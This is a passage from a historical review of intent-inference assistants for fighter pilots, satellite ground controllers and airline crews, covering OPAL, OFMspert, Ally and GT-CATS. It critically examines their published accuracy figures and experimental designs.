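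The benefits they considered most promising included working out how equipment failures and enemy threats would affect the mission, replanning routes, coordinating tactics between aircraft and helping a formation regroup quickly. These functions depend mainly on assessing the aircraft and its surroundings. A computer can calculate whether there is enough fuel for a detour without knowing why the pilot turned. Even a successful demonstration would therefore provide little evidence about OPAL.

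There is another reason to doubt that the early demonstrations tested intent inference severely. Lizza and colleagues remark that Demonstrations 2 and 3 needed little pilot action to accomplish difficult missions, and ask whether such an aircraft would need a pilot at all. When the pilot does little, a program that infers goals from actions has little evidence and few chances to be wrong. If the pilot mostly lets the computer's plan run, the program will usually be right to guess that the pilot is following it.

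### The missing accuracy figure

A search of the programme's open literature found no results from Demonstration 4 and no accuracy figure for OPAL in the Pilot's Associate. Such a figure may still exist, since much of the data in this field was classified or proprietary.

Without an accuracy figure, it is hard to judge whether the inferences were good enough to act on. Suppose a pilot performs 600 actions in an hour. If the program misinterprets 5 per cent of them, it makes 30 mistakes, or one every two minutes. At 1 per cent, it makes one every ten minutes. A pilot might accept the lower rate but not the higher, even though the program is right at least 95 per cent of the time in both cases.

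An overall accuracy percentage would not show when OPAL made its mistakes. Because OPAL tried the active plans first, it was likely to do worst when a threat made the pilot change plans, which is when help matters most. A useful test would measure how long OPAL took to detect such a change and how often it inferred one that hadn't happened.

The test would also need a comparison, such as a very simple program that assumes the pilot is always following the mission plan. That program would be right most of the time on an uneventful flight, so OPAL's added complexity would be justified only if it did better once the flight became eventful. The open record doesn't show whether it did. It also can't show whether a pilot who disliked the system's behaviour was objecting to a wrong inference or to an unwelcome action based on a correct one.

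### What the developers concluded

In another passage that Miller and Dorneich quote, Banks and Lizza wrote that the need to support human decision-making must drive the creation of an associate. This is a sound design rule, but it is too general to determine how much the computer has to know about the pilot.

Zenyuh and colleagues reported that, in their experience, psychological models meant to calculate the pilot's intentions, workload and focus of attention were "not effective". The models depended on information inside the pilot's head and on human intuition that the computer did not have. Pilots also said in interviews that they would accept help more readily if it depended on things they could observe.

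The alternative was to write permissions that depended on the situation. Given "On final approach, the landing gear should be fully extended," the computer can warn the pilot if the gear is still up, without knowing whether the cause is distraction, fatigue or a misunderstanding. "Reduce the pilot's workload when it is too high," by contrast, requires an estimate of the pilot's state.

This is persuasive for landing gear, because a pilot on final approach almost never has a good reason to leave it up. It is less persuasive for a turn in combat, which could be right for one goal and wrong for another. Zenyuh and colleagues' own example shows how hard it is to leave out the pilot's state. They began with the principle that the system must never seize control, then refined it to let the computer take over to prevent a crash, but only if recovery is beyond the pilot's "physical and cognitive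 abilities". The computer would still have to estimate those abilities.

These critics were reporting their experience as developers and gave no error rates. Their criticism also applies most strongly to attempts to model mental states. The claim for OPAL was narrower, since it inferred plans from control movements and the tactical situation.

Christopher Miller and Victor Riley, in the same Taylor and Reising volume, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Air Force work. They were helping to design the Army's helicopter associate and wanted to represent the crew's goals more explicitly. Goals are more general than plans, so they should be easier to track. If the computer can detect that a pilot is trying to survive a missile threat, it can show where the missile site is, even if it can't predict whether the pilot will turn, descend or retreat. However, this help is less specific, because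 a computer that has identified only the goal cannot safely perform the next step.

### Writing plans by hand and learning them from flights

Engineers on the Pilot's Associate had to write the same plan in more than one form. The Tactics Planner needed rules for selecting and carrying out a manoeuvre, and the interface needed a list of the information the manoeuvre required. Miller and Riley call this knowledge engineering perhaps the largest problem in developing an associate and, especially, in putting one into service. One reason was that several engineers had to keep their work consistent.

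Plans were hard to write consistently. In their paper in the Wright Laboratory volume, Levi and colleagues report that different engineers would write the same plan differently, and that one engineer might write it differently from day to day. In a handwritten version of the notch plan, an engineer left out the label that identifies the missile site to the interface, and no one noticed the resulting fault for a long time.

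To save computing time, the Tactics Planner's rules leave out the reasons for a manoeuvre, which made the plans harder to write. The notch rule gives a heading to fly when a radar is tracking the aircraft, but it contains no information about Doppler shifts or why the heading helps. Levi's group suspected that engineers would find it easier to write down general facts about radars and aircraft and have another program turn them into fast rules.

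Levi, Perschbacher and Shalin (1989), in *Learning Tactical Plans for Pilot Aiding*, gave an early account of this work. Their program used explanation-based learning, a method that can learn from a single example by working out why it succeeded. For the notch, the process went roughly as follows:

1. A pilot flew the manoeuvre in a simulator. The learning program had a stated goal, which was to make the missile site's radar switch from tracking back to searching.
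2. The program used its general knowledge, or domain theory, to build an explanation of how the pilot's actions had achieved that goal.
3. It replaced the details of the flight with variables, so that the plan would apply to other missile sites, and removed the intermediate reasoning.
4. A translator sorted the remaining conditions. Conditions that the pilot couldn't easily control, such as the radar's mode, became tests for selecting the plan. Those the pilot could control, such as the heading, became advice to give while the plan was running.
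5. A second translator worked out what information the pilot would need and produced the list for the interface.

This learning took place on the ground, so the aircraft would not have altered its own plans during a mission. *An Explanation-Based-Learning Approach to Knowledge Compilation* (Levi, Perschbacher and colleagues, 1992) describes the finished system as automating part of the offline work of adding knowledge to the Pilot's Associate and passing the changes to its other modules.

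Miller and Riley report that the learning program cut the time needed to develop a new tactical plan from about a week to about an hour. Human raters judged its information lists to be as accurate as those written by engineers, and more complete and consistent. But the plans mainly concerned defeating missile sites, and engineers had to supply the domain theory before the program could learn.

The saving would hold for a complete library only if the domain theory was small enough. Levi and colleagues compared the theory to a set of axioms, from which mathematicians can derive any number of theorems. If the comparison is right, a limited number of facts about aircraft and radars could produce a very large number of plans. In 1990 they still called this a conjecture. They also listed problems the method did not yet handle, including uncertainty, errors in the domain theory and the psychology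 of enemies and fellow pilots.

Writing plans faster would have helped OPAL with actions that no stored plan could explain, but not with choosing between explanations, because the learning program was given the goal and OPAL had to infer it. An explanation of why a notch defeats a radar doesn't show how often pilots use one or what else they might intend by the same turn. Each new plan that began with a left turn would also have given OPAL another possible explanation for a left turn.

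## Operator function models and OFMspert, 1986–1990

OPAL ran in a simulated fighter cockpit but had no published accuracy figure. In the same years, Christine Mitchell's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied intent inference in satellite ground control, a calmer setting where they could compare a program's interpretation of each action with a person's.

The setting was NASA's Multisatellite Operations Control Center in Greenbelt, Maryland. Its operators manage a shared pool of computers and communications lines that carries data from 16 satellites and the Space Shuttle to control rooms on the ground. According to Mitchell's 1990 report, a contact with a satellite lasts about ten minutes, and the centre can support five at once. An automatic schedule assigns equipment to each contact, but it can be twelve hours old and may assign a machine that has since broken down. The operator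 has to find a replacement quickly while watching the data from other satellites, replacing equipment that fails and answering requests for unscheduled contacts.

The group used a real-time simulation of this job, GT-MSOCC, which logged every command, page request and equipment failure.

Mitchell (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, gives a theoretical reason to expect inference to work in such jobs. She quotes the engineers Sheridan and Ferrell, who argued that people in highly constrained situations organise their behaviour into regular patterns because they benefit from doing so. A program that models the constraints can therefore predict much of what the operator will do.

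Mitchell also had evidence from a series of experiments at Georgia Tech that a simpler kind of aid, a program that gave advice, didn't improve performance. The main reason was that people either didn't ask for the advice or didn't take it. One program offered its recommendations unasked, and the researchers had to tone it down after a preliminary study because users were hostile to it. Mitchell's group wanted to build a program that would act as a subordinate, keeping track of the operator's work and helping with whatever was under way.

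### A model of the operator's job

The group's starting point was the operator function model, a network that represents how an operator might organise the work of controlling a system. It has three main properties:

- It is a hierarchy. Functions, such as controlling the current missions, divide into subfunctions, then tasks, and finally single actions.
- Each level can contain several activities that the operator carries out concurrently. Mitchell calls this property heterarchy. It allows the model to represent someone who is watching two satellites and replacing a computer for one of them.
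- The links between activities are events that start or end them, such as an equipment failure or the operator's own command. These enabling events are non-deterministic, which means that an event makes a set of activities reasonable without fixing which one comes next.

Formally, each node is a finite-state automaton, which is always in one of a limited number of states. In an ordinary automaton, a rule δ(*s*, *e*) gives one next state for each state *s* and event *e*. In a non-deterministic one, δ(*s*, *e*) is a set of possible next states. For example, δ(monitoring, recorder fails) might be {find out how long the contact will last, look for a spare recorder}. An operator can sensibly start with either, so a program that allowed only one order would report false errors.

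Actions in the model include information gathering and decisions as well as commands. Mitchell's August 1987 progress report describes this extension from manual to cognitive activities. Although a program can't observe a decision, it can log the operator's request for the display page that usually supports it.

OPAL searched its plan-goal graph upward from an unexplained action. But in an operator function model, an event in the controlled system usually activates the goal before the operator acts. For example, if a recorder fails, the operator should replace it, so the program predicts a replacement.

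The model is therefore prescriptive. It represents what a competent operator should be attending to, which may not be what the actual operator has in mind. An operator who hasn't noticed the failure does not intend to replace the recorder, but the program still treats replacement as a current plan. This helps remind operators of things they have missed, though it uses "intent" more loosely than usual.

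The operator function model was useful even when it wasn't used to infer what the operator intended. *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) compares a conventional keyboard interface with a display that used the model to set the contents and placement of its windows. Ten people used each. Those with the new display took an average of 57 seconds to detect that a software fault had stopped the flow of data, compared with 312 seconds for the others. They also detected hardware failures faster, in 43 seconds instead of 56. The new display used icons where the old one used pages of data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the model.

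### How ACTIN interprets an action

OFMspert, short for Operator Function Model Expert System, was the group's design for a computer assistant. Its Actions Interpreter, ACTIN, inferred intent using a blackboard, a shared data structure on which separate program modules build up an interpretation. The group borrowed the blackboard design from HASP, a Stanford program that was one of the few in artificial intelligence to deal with changing situations in real time.

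ACTIN's blackboard has four levels: goals, plans, tasks and actions. A goal is a function from the operator function model that is currently active. In the same way, a plan is an active subfunction, and a task is an active task. Modules called knowledge sources make the changes:

1. When an event occurs in the controlled system, a model-driven knowledge source retrieves the matching goal, plans and tasks from the operator function model. It fills in the details, such as the name of the satellite, and posts them on the blackboard.
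2. When the operator does something, a data-driven knowledge source posts the action at the lowest level.
3. It then looks up which types of task such an action can support, searches the blackboard for current tasks of those types, and links the action to every one it finds. These links are the inference of intent.
4. At intervals, or when an activity ends, an assessment knowledge source counts the actions that support each task and records when they occurred.

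The goals and plans thus come almost entirely from the state of the equipment, while the actions come from the operator. Mitchell's 1990 report allows for exceptions, in which ACTIN infers a new goal, plan or task from actions that the current ones can't explain.

ACTIN also needs a rule for when to discard information. If it discards a task too soon, it may later infer that the operator skipped a step. The designers therefore had it keep information until a definite event, such as the end of a satellite contact, made the information useless.

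### Replacing a failed recorder

In a 1988 paper printed in Mitchell's 1989 report, Patricia Jones, Mitchell and Kenneth Rubin trace ACTIN through a short episode. Two satellites, PM and GEO, are sending data when RUP2, the recording computer PM is using, fails.

| Event | Change on the blackboard |
|---|---|
| The control centre connects PM | ACTIN posts the goal of controlling PM, with plans to monitor its data and hardware. The tasks are to check the data at its control room, check the data at the equipment endpoints, and check the hardware |
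| The control centre connects GEO | ACTIN posts the same structure for GEO |
| The operator opens the main telemetry page | ACTIN links the request to the control-room data checks for both satellites |
| The operator opens the gateway telemetry page | ACTIN links it to the endpoint checks for both satellites |
| RUP2 fails | ACTIN posts a plan to replace RUP2. The tasks are to see which recorders are free now, find out how long the contact will last, find a recorder with no booking in that time, and issue the replacement command |
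| The operator opens the main telemetry page again | ACTIN links it to three tasks: the data checks for PM and GEO, and finding out how long the contact will last |
| The operator opens the schedule for another recorder, RUP1 | ACTIN links it to finding a recorder with no booking |
| The operator opens the schedule for NAS5, a communications line | ACTIN finds no current task that this supports and leaves it unlinked |

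The two requests for the main telemetry page are identical, but ACTIN interprets the second more broadly because the failure has added a task that the page could support. The schedule for RUP1 is stronger evidence that the operator is dealing with the failure, since only one current task calls for it.

Linking an action to every task it could support gives the operator what Jones and colleagues call "the benefit of the doubt". This avoids reporting omissions the operator didn't make, but it also hides some real ones. Suppose the operator opened the telemetry page the second time only to find out when PM's contact would end, and never looked at the data from GEO. ACTIN would still record another check on GEO. If GEO's data had stopped arriving, an assistant that relied on this record would not issue a reminder.

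The request for NAS5 could be a slip, because a communications line can't replace a recorder, or the operator could be preparing for the next satellite, which will need a line. As the 1988 paper describes it, ACTIN makes links only when an action arrives, so it would never explain such preparation. In Mitchell's 1990 report, the program keeps a list of unexplained actions and rechecks them in case a later event explains them.

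This was only a partial remedy, since people also look ahead to things that never happen. The group included planning and browsing in its diagram of the operator's job but didn't implement them in OFMspert, because they were hard to break down into tasks. Mitchell mentions the possibility of classifying every otherwise unexplained action as planning or browsing. That would have raised the share of explained actions to 100 per cent, but ACTIN could no longer have identified any action as a mistake.

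### Comparing ACTIN with an expert and with operators

Jones tested ACTIN in the two ways described earlier. The first test was against an expert's reading of logs from the ten operators who had used the conventional interface in the display experiment. The second was against what two operators said as they worked, over seven sessions each.

The results vary widely by type of action. The percentages below are averages across operators. The figures in brackets are total matches and total actions for the two talking operators, summed from the counts in Mitchell's 1989 report.

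| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert (%) | Agreement with operators' accounts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Commands** | | |
| Configure equipment for a contact | 100 | 100 (8 of 8) |
| Release equipment after a contact | 97.1 | 100 (61 of 61) |
| Answer a request for a contact | 91.4 | 96.2 (24 of 25) |
| Reconfigure after a scheduling failure | 91.2 | 60.8 (13 of 23) |
| Replace equipment | 75.3 | 94.8 (49 of 52) |
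| **Page requests** | | |
| Endpoint telemetry | 100 | 76.5 (59 of 77) |
| Main telemetry | 96.3 | 70.2 (70 of 100) |
| Interior telemetry | 87.1 | 84.3 (41 of 48) |
| Mission schedule | 66.7 | 85.7 (13 of 15) |
| Control-centre schedule | 50.3 | 75.5 (58 of 76) |
| Equipment schedule | 21.8 | 90.3 (29 of 35) |
| Events | 17.7 | 53.9 (18 of 33) |
| Pending requests | 16.7 | 33.3 (4 of 9) |

Mitchell's 1990 report prints the two sets of results under each other's captions. The individual counts in the 1989 report show which is which.

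ACTIN agreed with the expert on 75 to 100 per cent of commands, depending on the type, but on only about 17 per cent of requests for the pending page. Its agreement with the operators' own accounts ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. The 33 per cent figure is based on only nine requests for the pending page. One operator made six and agreed with ACTIN on four, and the other made three and agreed on none.

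The counts in the second test add up to 447 matches in 562 actions, or 80 per cent. The match rate was 92 per cent for commands but 74 per cent for page requests, which made up 70 per cent of the actions.

The two tests gave different results about which pages are hard to interpret. The expert and ACTIN almost always gave the same explanation for the main telemetry page, but the operators had a different reason in 30 cases out of 100. An aid tested only against the expert would have looked nearly perfect on that page. For equipment schedules, the expert agreed with ACTIN about a fifth of the time, while the operators agreed with it about nine times in ten.

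The difference may come from the methods or from the operators, who were different in each test. The expert worked from complete logs and could have taken a schedule request as preparation for something that came later. In the second test, the experimenter sometimes judged a reason by what the operator used next, which could have favoured the tasks ACTIN already had on its blackboard.

The standard for success was also modest. In Jones's statistical test, a match counted as significantly good if agreement was reliably above 50 per cent. An assistant that changed the operator's screen based on inferences that were right 60 per cent of the time would be a nuisance.

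Mitchell concluded that ACTIN compared favourably with human interpreters and that extending the operator function model would fix some of the mismatches. This conclusion seems fair for commands but partly a hope for page requests, because adding planning and browsing to the model would give each request more possible explanations, and ACTIN would still have to choose among them.

### Why looking reveals less than acting

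An operator usually has only one good reason to issue a given command. For example, the operator releases a satellite's equipment because the contact is over, and the simulator has just displayed a message saying so. ACTIN has already posted the task when the command arrives. Agreement in all 61 cases is therefore to be expected, and it shows that ACTIN's bookkeeping works.

A page request doesn't change the state of the equipment. The main telemetry page shows data for several satellites and the time when each contact will end, but the log records only that the operator opened the page, so ACTIN can't determine which line the operator read. Opening a page also takes almost no effort, so operators do it to prepare for a later problem or to pass the time, but they are more careful about disconnecting a computer that is receiving data from space.

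Commands don't always make the operator's intent clear either. ACTIN's interpretations matched the operators' on only 13 of 23 reconfigurations, and the expert's on three quarters of replacements. One possible reason for the mismatches over replacements is that some software faults raise no alarm. An operator who notices sparse data and replaces a suspect computer is then responding to a failure that ACTIN hasn't posted.

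This is a problem for any aid meant to help early. While the operator is looking through schedules for a spare recorder, a program that has correctly inferred the purpose can find one and save some work. By the time the operator types the replacement command, the search is over and the program can do little to help. ACTIN was most reliable at this later point, when its inferences were least useful. An aid that chooses displays has to infer the operator's purpose mainly from page requests.

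### Ally, an assistant that could act

The next version of OFMspert, called Ally, could control the equipment. James Bushman built it for his doctoral research, using a case study of two experienced people running GT-MSOCC together. One acted as assistant, taking on whatever the main operator handed over, giving reminders, and offering to complete partly finished jobs.

Ally did much the same through a screen of buttons and menus. The operator could delegate a small part of a job or all of it. After a computer failed, for example, the operator could ask Ally either to find a replacement or to find and install one. If the operator asked only for the search, Ally reported the result and offered to install the replacement.

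Ally did two things automatically. It continually checked the data at the ends of each satellite's equipment network and searched for the faulty component if something looked wrong. It also reminded the operator when a request from the system had gone unanswered for some time. If the operator declined its help, it didn't repeat the reminder, because the designers didn't want it to nag. It never replaced equipment without an instruction.

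Ally usually didn't have to infer the operator's intent, because the operator indicated it by clicking a button. This made Ally closer to an adaptable aid than an adaptive one. The operator function model supplied the menus and specified which step normally came next, but an error in ACTIN's interpretation of a page request could cause little harm.

Ten Air Force officer cadets at Georgia Tech took part in the experiment. Each worked with a human assistant and with Ally, in 24 sessions of about 45 minutes:

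- eight sessions of basic training;
- three of training with the human assistant, then four that counted;
- five of training with Ally, and four that counted.

Bushman compared the teams on 16 measures, including the time taken to deal with each type of failure and the number of correct answers to requests for contacts. Fourteen measures showed no significant difference at the 10 per cent level. On the other two, the cadets did better with Ally, dealing faster with software faults that stopped the flow of data and correctly answering more requests for unscheduled contacts.

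*ALLY*, a paper on the system, summarises the result as performance at least as good as with a human associate and "in some cases even better". The evidence for "even better" is weak. If the assistants were equally good, testing 16 measures at a 10 per cent threshold would still produce 1.6 significant differences on average, and the probability of two or more would be about 49 per cent if the measures were independent. With only ten people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference on the other 14 measures, so it does not establish that the teams were equal on them.

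Ally was poor at determining whether the centre could support an extra contact, because it tested one fixed period and couldn't detect that a contact would become possible if the operator waited 30 seconds. The cadets learned this and regularly checked its answers. Mitchell attributes their higher number of correct responses, one of Ally's two advantages over a human assistant, to this extra checking.

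Relying on Ally had the opposite effect with scheduling failures, which Ally couldn't anticipate. Cadets who left these problems to Ally didn't use their own ability to plan ahead. Those who did best left some tasks to Ally and did others themselves. Several also found ways of working with Ally that let them detect software faults sooner than either would have alone.

In questionnaires, the cadets rated Ally more efficient than the human assistant but less natural. Mitchell adds in *OFMspert* that users liked the flexible interface but wanted more ways to converse with the program and repair misunderstandings.

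The experiment shows that a computer can be a competent second operator in this job, but it provides much weaker evidence that intent inference helps. Ally's constant data monitoring and its button for instantly searching the schedules would have helped whatever the operator intended. To isolate the effect of inference, the researchers would have needed to compare Ally with a version that had the same buttons, monitoring and timed reminders but lacked ACTIN.

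### Letting operators see the interpretation

ACTIN wrote its interpretations to a log file, so operators could neither see nor correct them. Jones addressed this weakness in her doctoral work with GT-MOCA, the Georgia Tech Mission Operations Cooperative Assistant, which showed operators an interactive display of the activities it inferred were under way.

Mitchell (1999), in *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations*, lists five principles behind GT-MOCA: the human is in charge, each side can understand the other, the system is open and honest, the partners can manage trouble, and the operator can view the work from several perspectives. GT-MOCA displayed a picture of current activities, organised lists of important messages, and graphics of the equipment's state.

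NASA satellite controllers tested it on a simulator. Mitchell reports that they found it useful and performed better on certain parts of the job, while the team of one person and the computer did not differ significantly from the usual two-person team. As with Ally, the controllers received several aids at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of displaying the inferred activities.

Displaying the model also adds a monitoring task for an operator who checks it for mistakes. That may be acceptable in a control room during a ten-minute satellite contact, but a pilot under attack has less time to correct a diagram of their own intentions.

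Mitchell's group later used OFMspert's failed predictions to improve the model. A system called Apprentice recorded each operator action that OFMspert hadn't predicted. Operators could then replay the case and edit the model without a software engineer. Apprentice treated an unexplained action as a possible gap in the model, whereas OPAL treated it as a possible pilot error. Mitchell's group had not yet tested Apprentice when she described it in 1999. By then Todd Callantine, who had helped move OFMspert to new computers, had extended the approach from satellites to airliners.

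## Tracking airline pilots' use of autopilot modes in the 1990s

Mitchell's group began its airliner work with the Boeing 727, a jet from the 1960s. Serena Smith Verfurth wrote an operator function model for its crew and applied OFMspert to data from a 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The model covered flight from cruise to approach and assigned three functions each to the pilot flying and the pilot not flying. It left out the flight engineer, who mostly ran checklists.

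Govindaraj and Mitchell, in *Operator Modeling in Commercial Aviation*, describe a few seconds of one descent towards Denver. The pilot pulled the throttles back to idle at 31,000 feet, and three seconds later turned the knob that sets the rate of descent. OFMspert linked the knob adjustment to the task of changing airspeed. This was a good inference because, with the engines idling, a pilot controls speed by descending more or less steeply.

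Two expert pilots each reviewed 106 actions and found nine wrong links, an error rate of about 8 per cent. OFMspert's results were worse when checked against the satellite operators' own accounts. But the pilots judged each action while looking at the program's display, which may have led them to accept any interpretation that seemed plausible.

Govindaraj and Mitchell called the project a successful first step, but five years later Callantine and colleagues wrote that its outcome was "not as successful as anticipated". Both judgements can be right, because the experts checked only activities that the model included, and the model didn't include hand-flying.

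Operator function models handle hand-flying poorly because they are finite-state models, which need an event to mark where one activity ends and the next begins. Tuning a radio to a new beacon is such an event, but a pilot holding a heading by hand in gusty air moves the controls constantly, by amounts that depend on how far the aircraft has drifted. A slight roll to the right may be a correction for a gust or the start of a turn, and the two can be told apart only by how the roll develops. If a designer counted any roll of more than ten degrees as a turn, the program would miss gentle turns and mistake large corrections for turns.

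Govindaraj and Mitchell concluded that the method worked best on flights with a lot of autopilot use, and that a newer cockpit might suit it better.

### Modes and the altitude dial

The Boeing 757 and 767 had the newer "glass" cockpit, with screens in place of many dials. Their pilots do much of their navigating by choosing flight modes, each of which makes the autopilot control the aircraft in a particular way. The pilot sets a target, such as an altitude, on a panel between the two seats and presses a switch to engage a mode. The autopilot then makes the continuous corrections that the 727 model could not handle, which leaves the pilot with a series of separate actions that a computer can log.

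The computer can also read which mode the autopilot has engaged, so it has a record of the result moments after a pilot presses a switch. OFMspert had no similar way to check why an operator opened a page.

Two modes for climbing and descending matter most here:

- *Vertical navigation* follows a profile of altitudes and speeds that the crew has entered in the flight management computer. It saves fuel.
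- *Flight level change* climbs or descends quickly to the altitude on the dial. Pilots can use it without reprogramming the computer.

Neither mode will engage until the pilot sets the altitude dial to a different altitude from the aircraft's current one. A pilot who has to descend therefore turns the dial first for either mode, so the turn alone does not show which mode will follow.

Pilots also found the modes confusing. The 757/767 has eight modes for turning, ten for pitch and seven for engine thrust, and some of them engage by themselves. Callantine and colleagues cite a survey in which airline pilots said they often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also describe the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, where the crew had accidentally engaged a descent mode that gave no altitude protection. The mode engaged because the pilots entered a lower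 altitude while within 200 feet of the previously set altitude, and the accident might not have happened if they had been 205 feet from it. Mitchell's group hoped that a program that could follow a pilot's use of modes could support a tutor or assistant to help with such problems.

### How GT-CATS makes its predictions

Callantine's program was the Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System (GT-CATS), later shortened to CATS. GT-CATS picks the one mode that best fits the situation and predicts the actions needed to use it, whereas OFMspert uses a broad linking rule. These predictions can be wrong, so the program also needs a way to recover when they are.

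Its activity model extends the operator function model with a level for modes. It divides a flight into climb, cruise and descent, and these into seven subphases. Each subphase contains functions, such as descending to an altitude. Each function is divided into the modes that can perform it, and each mode into the tasks, subtasks and actions involved in using it. Most modes have one task for setting up and engaging them, and another for monitoring and adjusting them.

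The designers allowed no ambiguity above the level of modes. At any moment, the situation must determine one function for the aircraft's direction (turn or hold a heading) and one for its height (climb, descend or hold an altitude), but the choice of mode can be uncertain. Since one physical action can serve several modes, the model holds a separate copy of it for each use. For example, turning the altitude dial to prepare vertical navigation and turning it to prepare flight level change are separate entries.

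GT-CATS chooses among these entries using information about what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing. Information about what it is doing comes from the state space, a set of 28 variables. Seven describe the aircraft's position and motion, eleven describe the autopilot's modes and settings, and ten come from the flight management computer.

The second comes from what Callantine and colleagues call the limiting operating envelope. Its long-term part is the flight plan, which includes the route and any speed and altitude restrictions along it. Its short-term part is the latest clearance, an instruction from air traffic control such as "turn left heading 290, climb to 10,000 feet". The clearance takes priority if the two conflict.

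This arrangement removes much of the difficulty that OPAL faced. OPAL had to infer a fighter pilot's next goal because no controller announces it. GT-CATS receives the goal as data and infers only how the pilot will pursue it. But a real airliner would have to supply the clearance in a form the program could read, and for this Callantine and colleagues looked to datalink, which sends clearances to the cockpit digitally. They also assumed that the crew had entered the flight plan correctly. If a crew enters the wrong waypoint, GT-CATS treats it as part of the plan.

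The program compares the state space with the limits and turns the result into short statements called context specifiers, such as "altitude below limits" or "vertical profile programmed". The thresholds are exact. For example, a heading is within limits if it is no more than half a degree from the heading in the clearance.

GT-CATS then checks these statements against a live copy of the activity model. The program predicts an activity if the current statements satisfy all of its conditions and the activity above it in the model is also predicted. Some activities have two alternative sets of conditions, and meeting either set is enough. The search starts at the top of the model and skips everything beneath an activity whose conditions fail, so in cruise the program never checks the entries for climbing.

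The mode-level rules describe which mode a well-trained pilot would normally choose. If the programmed profile matches the clearance, the program predicts vertical navigation. If it doesn't, and the aircraft has more than 2,000 feet to climb or descend, the program predicts flight level change.

In one recorded flight, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet on a heading of 345 degrees when the crew receives clearance to turn to 290 degrees and climb to 10,000 feet. Forty statements about the situation are true, including that the altitude and heading are outside limits and that the vertical profile is programmed. GT-CATS predicts that the crew will set the heading dial, set the altitude dial and press the vertical navigation switch. Within 33 seconds, it has matched the heading and switch actions to its predictions and reported that the altitude setting is late, because 30 seconds have passed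 without one.

### Revising an explanation

When a pilot does something that GT-CATS hasn't predicted, the program doesn't at once treat it as a mistake. It goes through what Callantine and colleagues call the revision process:

1. It finds every copy of the action that could support a function the crew should now be performing.
2. It waits for the aircraft's state to change. In the recorded examples, the wait is about 24 seconds.
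3. It checks whether the mode above any of those copies has become active in the live model since the pilot acted.
4. If one has, it explains the action as part of that mode and withdraws its predictions for the competing mode.
5. If none has, it reports a possible error.

The process lets pilots choose any suitable mode without setting off a warning, but it can also accept actions that may be signs of confusion. Later in the same flight, the pilot pressed the switch for vertical navigation although that mode was already engaged. GT-CATS hadn't predicted the press, but 24 seconds later it explained the press as supporting vertical navigation. The pilot may have pressed the switch out of habit, or may have lost track of the mode, which is the problem the project set out to address. If the pilot had lost track, GT-CATS treated evidence of that problem as normal use of the mode.

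In the example of the altitude dial, the revision process recovers only part of the pilot's plan. The aircraft is descending in vertical navigation when a clearance changes its heading, altitude and speed. GT-CATS predicts that the pilot will stay in vertical navigation and adjust the speed within it. The log then runs as follows, counting from the altitude setting:

| Seconds | Pilot's action | GT-CATS's response |
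|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sets the new altitude | Explains it as an adjustment to vertical navigation |
| 17 | Presses the switch for flight level change | Has no matching prediction, and waits |
| 18 | Sets a new speed on the dial | Has no matching prediction, and waits |
| 41 | | Explains the switch press and the speed setting as part of flight level change |

The final interpretation is inconsistent. It assigns the switch and the speed to flight level change, but assigns the altitude setting that prepared for them to vertical navigation. GT-CATS reinterprets only actions it failed to predict. It had predicted an altitude setting, so it did not reinterpret that setting even when the next action showed what it was for.

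The researchers counted the altitude explanation as wrong, which is fair if the pilot meant to use flight level change from the start. But the log would be the same if the pilot had set the altitude intending to use vertical navigation, then switched when the descent looked too slow. In that case, GT-CATS's explanation matched the pilot's intention for 17 seconds.

Callantine and colleagues propose treating altitude setting as a task separate from any mode, because pilots set the altitude whenever a controller clears them to a new one. GT-CATS would then replace the wrong explanation with a less specific one, that the pilot was complying with the clearance. This is true but doesn't help predict which switch the pilot will use next.

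### Ten pilots and fifty flights

*Human-Centered Design of Human-Computer-Human Dialogs in Aerospace Systems*, Mitchell's progress report for February to July 1994, described a plan to test GT-CATS with fifteen pilots. The pilots would explain their use of modes aloud, and the researchers would compare these explanations with the program's. The final study used ten pilots and instead checked the program's explanations against the engaged mode. Pilots still gave their reasons aloud, but only where these weren't obvious.

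All ten pilots were qualified to fly the 757/767. Two were captains and eight were first officers, with an average of 3.2 years on the type. Each flew alone, using a mouse to operate a simulated cockpit shown on three monitors. After a practice flight, they flew five scenarios: two from Atlanta to Birmingham, two from Charlotte to Atlanta, and one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The session took about four and a half hours.

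The researchers wrote the clearances to make pilots use many different modes. They left out any clearance that required reprogramming the flight management computer, because the simulator couldn't handle it. GT-CATS was therefore not tested on one of the more complicated things that pilots do in such a cockpit. The pilots rated the simulator as realistic on the whole and gave its vertical navigation good marks. The vertical navigation rating matters because pilots would have avoided a badly simulated mode, and the program would have looked worse at predicting its use.

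The fifty flights produced 2,089 actions, about 42 per flight. The percentages below come from Callantine and colleagues. The corresponding numbers of actions are approximate because they are calculated from these rounded percentages.

| Outcome | Share of actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GT-CATS predicted the action and explained it correctly | 51% | 1,065 |
| The revision process explained it correctly | 28% | 585 |
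| Adjustments to the program would probably explain it | 13% | 272 |
| The pilot made an error | 2% | 42 |
| An explanation needs further research | 6% | 125 |

As built, GT-CATS correctly explained 79 per cent of the pilots' actions. It misinterpreted or couldn't explain the rest, about nine per flight, including their errors.

Of the 79 per cent, the 51 per cent is more relevant to an assistant that prepares displays or offers reminders, because it must predict what the pilot is about to do. The other 28 per cent comes from the revision process, which explains actions after the event. When a pilot presses the switch for flight level change and that mode engages, explaining the press as an attempt to engage it adds little to what the panel already shows. Explaining the use of a dial is harder because the same dial serves several modes. The 28 per cent is still useful for avoiding false alarms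 about valid actions.

The 51 per cent also depends on the choice of scenarios. When planning them, the researchers included low-altitude clearances for which the model would predict vertical navigation but they thought pilots would quite likely use flight level change. They did this partly to exercise the revision process. The program might have predicted more of the actions on a quieter flight. The model also did not account for workload, and the researchers found that pilots chose simpler modes as they got busier. They did not compare the program with a simpler one, such as one that always predicts that the pilot will keep the current mode, so it's hard to tell how much the activity model contributed.

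Results also varied between pilots. GT-CATS misinterpreted more of the actions of pilots who selected one mode and almost immediately changed to another. Callantine and colleagues attributed this "browsing" partly to curiosity about the simulator and partly to poor first choices. The curiosity would fade with practice, but an assistant should be able to follow a pilot who picks the wrong mode and corrects it.

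### From 79 to 94 per cent

Callantine and colleagues' headline figure of 94 per cent "with minor adjustments" includes both the 13 per cent and the 2 per cent in the table.

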